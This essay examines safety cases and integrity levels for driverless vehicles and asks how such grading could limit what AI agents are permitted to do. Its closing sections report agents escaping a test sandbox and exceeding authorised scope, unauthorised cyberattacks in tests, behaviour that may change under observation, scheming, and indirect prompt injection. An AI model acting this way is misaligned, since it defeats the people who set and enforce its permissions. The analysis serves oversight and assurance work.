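UL wrote ANSI/UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, with the company Edge Case Research. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as goal-based and aimed at vehicles at SAE Levels 3 to 5. Most of the standard lists topics that a safety case must address, with long lists of prompts about things a developer might forget, such as unusual road conditions.

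ISO 26262 rates hazards one at a time, so a vehicle with a hundred hazards that are each just tolerable could still carry an intolerable risk overall. A prompt in UL 4600 fills this gap by highly recommending that developers add up the risk of the whole vehicle, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains.

Under UL 4600, a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough needs at least two figures as evidence, the rate of missed objects and the rate of "ghost" objects that aren't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a pre-publication version of the standard. But UL 4600 sets no limit for either figure and doesn't prescribe how to measure them. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) notes that the standard has no pass or fail criteria for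 safety. The developer has to define what "safe" means for the product.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment. The assessor examines how thorough the safety case is but does not confirm that the vehicle is safe. Braband and Schäbe point to a warning in the preface of the 2019 draft that conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle.

Once the product is in service, developers must keep testing the safety case with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. The shuttle's developer could record how far away each person was when the network first detected them. If 6 of the first month's 1,500 people were closer than 30 metres, the late-detection rate is 4 in 1,000. The developer then has evidence against the claim before anyone gets hurt, while a count of collisions would still be zero.

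Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, say that developers often don't state how an indicator contributes to safety. They propose an argument that spells this out, and further indicators to check that the first ones work as expected. The shuttle needs such a check because a person whom the network never detects has no first-detection distance, so the worst failures would be missing from the log. The developer would have to compare the log with another source, such as the laser sensor.

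### Arguing for a learned component with AMLAS

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. For the learned part, the University of York developed AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It takes developers through six stages, and at each one they produce both evidence and a piece of the argument. For the shuttle's network, the stages could run as follows:

- **Scope:** the safety analysis of the whole shuttle gives the network its job, to detect anyone on the crossing in time.
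- **Requirements:** developers turn this into measurable targets, such as a maximum miss rate, and state the conditions in which the targets apply, such as rain or darkness.
- **Data:** they show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so that people in wheelchairs or under umbrellas appear often enough.
- **Learning:** they justify the type of network and how they trained it.
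- **Verification:** they test it against the targets with data that played no part in training.
- **Deployment:** they check that it still works inside the shuttle, and that the shuttle can cope when it errs.

The steps in AMLAS resemble EASA's learning assurance, but they produce an argument that fits into the shuttle's safety case. That argument can connect a claim about a crossing to the images that support it. But AMLAS leaves the developer to choose and justify the miss rate, so two teams could follow it faithfully and reach very different standards.

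### How regulators use safety cases for driverless vehicles

The EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, which combine tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, continuous monitoring after release and a data recorder in each vehicle. They must also submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and the vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

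According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, makes the same point about the January draft, which set no single performance threshold.

Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. The first, from 1958, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, and a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The second, from 1998, includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the responsible working party, quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*,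 expected January 2027, and the British government also expected early 2027.

Under mutual recognition, if one authority accepts a weak safety case, the vehicle can enter countries whose own officials never assessed it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence would apply to countries that receive approved vehicles. Britain's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A fixed pass mark would limit the risk of weak approvals, because a lenient authority would have less room for judgement. The forum's working party has instead been drafting guidance on evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says should help authorities apply the rules consistently. China said it was writing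 a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, type approval covers the technical requirements, a separate authorisation decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a regulator monitors it in use. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles that will guide authorisation, proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Some respondents had wanted a higher standard, but the government answered that nobody had defined a measurable one and that a higher standard would delay deployment.

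The draft principles describe behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and the government reasons that if vehicles behave this way, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. That inference needs other evidence, because a shuttle that fails to detect 1 person in 1,000 would still have about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 crossings. The Act partly covers this gap by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year.

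Britain has had little practice with any of this. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) wrote in June that the government had not listed any vehicles as automated under the earlier 2018 law. The roads minister expected the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

### Waymo's case and its crash record

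Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the framework for its safety case, which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises. Waymo sorts hazards into layers and sets acceptance criteria for them. Before release, the case is a prediction that the remaining risk is acceptable, and experience on the road should increase confidence in that prediction. A separate "Case Credibility Assessment" examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence deserve trust.

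On its website, Waymo separates the case from its crash statistics. It uses the case to decide whether a vehicle is ready, and treats the statistics as a check afterwards. This is the right order, since a company cannot have a crash record before it deploys. Waymo's latest figures and a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, are as follows:

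| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes, against human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For serious crashes, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports 55 fewer, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Clubic also reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figures because drivers don't report every injury crash. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would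 still be about three quarters.

The distance is close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated for a fleet without any deaths, but Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Those miles also span several years of software updates.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and put the share at 22% of 736 reports involving automated vehicles from all companies. They could calculate a rate for Waymo only because it volunteers its driverless mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current reporting system was not good enough to monitor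 a large expansion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, because the result may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that overall figures can be used as public relations and to play down unusual failures and traffic jams.

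The first objection matters less to a passenger, who benefits whatever the cause, than to a regulator who requires a careful and competent driver. Beating the average doesn't prove that Waymo meets this standard, although a reduction of about 80% is a large margin. Koopman's objection is a good reason to keep the safety case. The crash record strongly supports a claim about injuries in the cities it covers, but it can't show how the cars would handle a situation that none of them has met.

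### When the case is only paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. The official Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards.

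Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, explains why this can happen to honest engineers. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be dangerous. *SCAV'18* (2018), from a workshop on autonomous vehicles, raises the related worry that safety cases are expert judgements, which remain uncertain even when the argument is neatly structured.

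Defenders reply that a good safety case is written as the product is developed. Feakins and colleagues, who call a case written at the end "paper safety", think it should follow the product from the start of development until it is scrapped, and record how engineers reduced each risk. This is a fair answer to the Nimrod example, where the case came decades after the design decisions. But a company that has spent years on a driverless car is also under pressure to approve it, so starting early doesn't remove the bias. Feakins and colleagues also criticise current safety cases for the most advanced AI models because they focus on the decision to release.

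Another reply is to have an independent assessor attack the argument. An assessor who earns credit for successful rebuttals has the opposite bias from the developer's. The "risk case" was designed to replace safety cases altogether, but Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected it.

The best reply may be that fixed levels suffer from the same bias. Boeing classified the MCAS failure too low partly because of its assumption about how pilots would react. A safety case would have required evidence for that assumption, and the slow response in Boeing's own simulator test would have been a rebuttal. This would have helped only if Boeing had shown that result to the assessor. Regulators therefore need the right to see the developer's unfavourable results as well as the finished argument.

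### Levels for the claims within a case

*Risk Management Core* (2023) divides a safety case into two parts. The primary argument explains why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust that evidence. The writer of the case has to supply the primary argument, but an assurance level can determine how rigorous the confidence argument must be.

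The shuttle shows how this might work. Its developer has now added the laser sensor and slowed the shuttle to 10 km/h near the crossing. The ratings, which use the ISO 26262 scales, are illustrative:

| Claim | Likely result if it is false | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The laser sensor stops the shuttle for any object in its path | The shuttle hits someone at low speed (S2, E4, C3) | ASIL C |
| The network detects people early enough for gentle braking | The shuttle brakes hard and a standing passenger falls (S1, E4, C3) | ASIL B |
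| The screen shows the right next stop | A passenger gets off in the wrong place (S0) | QM |

If the shuttle went through the crossing at 20 km/h, the first claim could move up to S3 and ASIL D. If heavy rain could defeat both the network and the laser sensor, the network's claim would have to be as strong as the sensor's.

The laser sensor uses conventional parts and code, so the usual ASIL C requirements apply to it. For the network, the developer could use AMLAS to build the argument, and the assessor would have to judge whether that argument justifies ASIL B. A combined scheme is weakest at this step, because ASIL B would not have a precise meaning for the network.

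Regulators could set more precise requirements for each level without prescribing how to build a network. They could specify how independent the assessor must be, whether a separate team has to collect the test data, what statistical confidence a claim needs and how soon the developer must act when an indicator passes its limit. Developers could still choose their own argument, but they could not accept weaker evidence for the claims that are hardest to prove.

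## Can the same scheme decide what a general-purpose AI agent may do?

A general-purpose AI agent uses a large AI model to plan its own steps and carries them out with software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Test evidence can limit how often such an agent may take a particular dangerous action, provided something outside the agent enforces the limit. Grading an agent with open-ended access to a computer is much harder, because nobody can list everything it might do, and some of its failures may depend on an attacker or on the agent's own aims. Most current schemes instead grade what a model can do, what people use it for or how closely someone supervises it, and few include how often it fails dangerously.

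### Turning test results into permission

Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its servers. The agent takes 200 actions a day, each of which could cause a severe loss, such as wiping a customer database, and the company will tolerate one such loss in ten years. The agent takes 730,000 actions over ten years, so it may fail dangerously on at most 1 action in 730,000. By the 3/p rule, the company needs about 2.2 million trials without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit.

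The company then changes the agent's permissions so that only 2 actions a day can delete anything. The agent will take 7,300 of these actions in ten years, so the company can tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 7,300, and about 22,000 trials without a failure are enough to support that rate. The agent is no more reliable than before, but the company needs only a hundredth as many trials.

The original target of one loss in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. The company needed millions of trials because the agent acts so often, not because the target was strict.

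The same arithmetic turns a given amount of evidence into a permitted number of dangerous actions:

| Trials without a dangerous failure | Failure rate they support | Actions allowed if one loss in 10 years is tolerable | Actions allowed if one loss in 100 years is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a year | 10 a year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 a year | 100 a year |
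| 2.2 million | 1 in 730,000 | 200 a day | 20 a day |

The table depends on the usual conditions for the 3/p rule. For an agent, the trials must resemble its real work, the count must restart with any new model, instructions or tool, and someone must notice damage even if it appears weeks later. The table also assumes that the company has correctly listed the actions that can cause the loss, that the agent cannot cause it in any other way, and that no action can cause a worse loss than the one the company considered.

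The hard part is probably building 22,000 realistic and different situations in which an agent might wipe a database. Computing time is rarely the obstacle, since testers can run many copies of an agent at once.

The calculation also covers only one company. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and each accepts one loss in ten years, about 100 will lose a database each year. Copies of the agent make the same mistakes, so many of those losses could happen in the same week.

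### Developers' capability thresholds

Large AI developers use a different kind of grade. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. Each framework describes dangerous things a model might become able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards.

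The approach spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement among the main frameworks on which capabilities to watch, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

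Both these levels and SILs match precautions to danger, and Feakins and colleagues call the levels a "potential analogue" of SILs. They would like the industry to write standards for the individual hazards under each level, as ISO 26262 does for cars, and they think this is worth doing despite long-standing doubts about SILs.

Both schemes match precautions to danger, but a SIL also limits how often a safeguard may fail, while a capability level mainly specifies which safeguards the developer must have. A SIL applies to one function in one setting, but a model has the same capability level wherever people use it, even if one company uses it to draft advertisements and another lets it make payments.

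Authority matters less for the hazards that developers had in mind. A model that explains how to make a weapon needs no authority to be dangerous, because a person carries out the harm. For an agent that can delete databases or move money, permissions matter at least as much as capability.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a related criticism of frameworks that set a threshold at whether a model can finish a task alone, such as earning its own money. A model that needs one click of approval would fall below that threshold, but in practice it is about as risky as one that needs none.

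### Who decides what is tolerable?

Raman and colleagues describe capability as an "(imperfect) proxy for risk". Basing thresholds directly on risk would be more logical, but they warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions. Such estimates may give a very wide range instead of a clear threshold.

The reverse calculation also needs a tolerable loss rate. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that no AI developer had explicitly set one for the most serious AI risks. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, but AI developers set theirs implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and outsiders usually can't tell what it is.

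Campos and colleagues propose that developers state a tolerance, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Developers would then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they block. Any two of the three determine the third, so a fixed tolerance and the available safeguards would determine the most dangerous model a developer may release. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation because few safeguards exist for the gravest risks.

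This applies the reverse reading to capability. The required standard for the safeguards is also closer to a SIL than the capability levels are, because it specifies how well a protection must work.

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no finite amount of evidence would be enough. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring the responsible company to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", the point where the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That principle gives a company a reason to stop, but it doesn't produce a number for the calculation.

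The objection is much weaker for ordinary losses. A company can decide how often it is willing to lose its own database, as plant owners already decide how often they will accept a ruptured vessel. When other people would bear the loss, a regulator should probably set the acceptable rate.

### The EU AI Act and statistical certificates

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers: prohibited, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. The tier depends mainly on what people use the system for. High-risk uses include recruitment, law enforcement and the courts. Developers of systems for these uses will have to pass a conformity assessment, keep detailed documentation and provide for human oversight. General-purpose models have separate duties, which become stricter above a certain amount of training computation.

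Levy and Perl point out that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no method for checking that a system meets one. They cite legal scholars who find the tiers rigid and note that developers largely certify their own systems. Like IEC 61508, the Act links consequence to required evidence, but it does not use failure rates. It also contains little about agents in particular, because the EU wrote it before they were common.

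To fill the gap, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and that a statistical test then determine whether a system passes. This would separate the value judgement from the engineering, which seems right. But their method deliberately excludes malicious inputs, and it measures how random changes to an input affect the output. That measure suits agents poorly, because each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next.

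### Grades for an agent's autonomy

Other proposals grade the authority itself. Feng and colleagues use five levels, based on the role of the agent's user. Applied to the server agent, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time |
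| L3 | Consultant | Advises while the agent leads, and can pause it but not take over |
| L4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature |
| L5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, so a developer can run a very capable agent at L1. The levels describe how closely people supervise an agent, not how much harm it could do. An agent that only does sums could run unwatched at L5 and harm nobody. An L4 agent could wipe a database because an engineer approved its request without reading it. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that an agent with bad aims might exploit careless approval.

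They also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument that it stays at or below a given level, and an outside body would test this before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or working environment. This ties authority to evidence that the agent asks for help when it should, but not to evidence that its suggestions are good.

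Their method for measuring autonomy is less suitable for deciding what an agent may do. Testers run the agent with no help, then add help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. If the chosen rate were 95%, an agent that completed 96% of its tasks alone would be at L5, even if it wiped databases in some of the other 4%.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) come closer to the approach of safety engineers in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The capability level sets the upper limit on autonomy. Starting from that limit, reviewers lower the autonomy level one step at a time until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company should redesign the system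 before using it.

At A3, the agent may carry out a series of steps if a person approves them, if it can undo them, or if there is some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves changes to a shared code repository, where engineers can restore the earlier version. An agent that sends commands to a chemical process fails this test.

They describe two systems that ExxonMobil uses below their capability:

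- One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue the whole goal alone (A4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Engineers can check its results against the true data and reverse its repairs.
- The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (A3), but it only gives advice (A2). Nobody can independently check many of its conclusions, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment after installing it in a well.

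The difference between the two systems matches the conditions for a good monitor, which are a checkable output and a safe fallback. The framework also lets the company raise or lower an agent's authority without reassessing its capability. Its weak point is deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which reviewers do with the company's own questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues report no failure rate for either system, so another company could use the same framework and reach a different answer.

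*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve scales, including how many people a mistake could affect, whether anyone can undo it and which systems the agent can reach. The total determines which of three tiers of controls applies, but a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, which calls for measures such as outside validation. Without that rule, an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would look harmless because its average would be below 1.2.

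The rule is cautious, but it could put very different agents in the same tier. Access to outside systems scores 3, so an agent that orders stationery from a supplier's website might need the same tier as one that trades shares.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Scheme | What the grade depends on | What the grade changes | Can evidence of few dangerous failures earn more authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
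| Developers' capability thresholds | What the model could do or help someone do | The safeguards | No |
| EU AI Act | What people use the system for | The developer's duties | No |
| Levy and Perl | A failure probability that an authority sets | Whether the system passes | Yes, but there are no grades of authority |
| Feng and colleagues | How much the user takes part | The highest level at which the agent may run | No, only evidence that it stays at its level |
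| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, then risk and reversibility | How far the agent may act alone | Yes, through the company's own judgement |
| Liu and colleagues | Twelve risk scores and the autonomy level | The controls | No |

None of them has both a graded scale of authority and a stated failure rate for each grade. EASA's caps on learned components are firmer, but they only prohibit certain uses.

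### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases could fill some of the gap, and developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have worked on them for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't do the harm, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could do the harm but wouldn't. A company that has given an agent permission to delete databases can't use an inability argument, so it needs one of the other two, which are harder to support.

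Barrett and colleagues also tried to measure how confident a reader should be in such a case. They took a small part of a published argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part had seven components that all had to be true, so a reader had to be 99.3% confident in each one to be 95% confident in the conclusion. For an argument with 30 components, the reader would need to be 99.8% confident in each. They doubt that anyone can be that confident in judgements about future events, although several separate arguments for the same claim might make it easier.

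Standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C specify how much work is enough for a given risk, while developers of frontier AI have to decide this for themselves.

Feakins and colleagues criticise these cases for concentrating on the decision to release, and also question their focus on catastrophe. One influential framework counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, so it would exclude a flaw that wiped one company's database. Most decisions about an agent's permissions concern smaller losses like this.

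### A general-purpose agent has no single function

Engineers assign a SIL to a specific safety function, such as stopping a blade within one second. An agent that can browse the web, run code and send email has no comparably specific function. Ziosi and colleagues note that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A frontier system's capabilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the other software around it.

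A company can restore a bounded function by restricting an agent's permissions, as it did when it cut the server agent's dangerous actions from 200 a day to 2. But permissions that look harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer records and post on a public forum can leak those records. Analysts therefore have to examine combinations of permissions, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each new tool.

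The restriction also has to work, and in 2026 several failed. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. Another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company paused tool use by its most capable models while it investigated. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that OpenAI disclosed inappropriate contact between its agents and American and Australian government websites.

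In each case the agents could do more than their developers had intended, so a calculation based on the intended permissions would have been wrong. The software that enforces an agent's permissions is a safety function in the ordinary sense. Its developers can specify it, test it and assign it an assurance level, which should reflect the worst thing the agent could do without it.

### Most failed tasks are harmless

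Even SIL 1 allows at most 1 dangerous failure in 10 demands. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes with 50% or 80% success. At those lengths, a model fails 5 or 2 tasks in 10, respectively, which seems to put it well outside SIL 1.

The comparison is misleading because most failed tasks aren't dangerous. The agent may give up, or write a program that doesn't run. Suppose it fails 1 task in 5, and 1 failure in 10,000 does serious damage. The dangerous failure rate is then 1 task in 50,000. IEC 61508 makes the same distinction in calculating the share of a valve's failures that leave it safely closed. Nobody has published the share of agents' failures in ordinary work that are harmless, and it can't be inferred from the success rate.

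The two rates can even move in opposite directions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, but it also continued without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. A test that counts only finished tasks would show this as progress. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

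In this case, evidence limited a model's authority, although Rai gives no figure for the bar. OpenAI withheld the model entirely instead of releasing it with fewer permissions. It plans to find out what caused the regression and to keep working on the underlying model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured dangerous behaviour more directly. It tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. The model carried out an unauthorised attack in more than a quarter of the runs, according to Eastern Eye. Its predecessor did so in fewer than a tenth, and an older model never did so in a smaller set of tests.

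These figures can't go into the table of permitted actions because the institute tested the models on cyberattacks, not ordinary office work. But they show that a new version can be much worse than the old one, which is a strong reason not to let it inherit the old one's permissions.

### Attackers and the agent's own aims

The 3/p rule assumes that situations arise in the same proportions in real use as in testing, but an attacker can change those proportions. Suppose the server agent wipes a database only when a log file contains one strange sentence, which happens by chance in 1 action in 100,000. The company would probably see no failure in 22,000 trials, but an attacker who discovers the sentence can put it in the log right away and trigger the wipe.

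Such attacks are common enough to have a name, indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which researchers manipulated two coding assistants by putting invisible characters in configuration files. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in wording or format, so an attacker may not need many attempts to find a version that works.

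Sometimes the user is the attacker. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. A count of an agent's errors would not include harm it causes by doing what its user wants.

An agent's own aims cause a related problem. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless. The institute cautioned that the model's behaviour may have depended partly on knowing it was in a simulation. If a model can tell a test from real work, even 2.2 million clean trials might show only how it behaves in tests. A relay cannot make this distinction, and none of the functional safety standards has a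 method for assessing a component that can.

Developers can reduce such behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which a training method cut the rate of scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1%. That is still far from the 1 in 7,300 that the server agent needs even if it takes only two dangerous actions a day. The tests were meant to provoke scheming, though, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

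A limit on the damage an agent can do does not depend on the agent's aims. The company could keep every deleted database for 30 days in a separate store that the agent cannot reach. Deleting a database would then cause the same loss, a few hours of work to restore the data, whether the agent was confused, hijacked or scheming. The company would need far less evidence about the agent, but it would need good evidence about the store, which is a simple system that engineers already know how to test.
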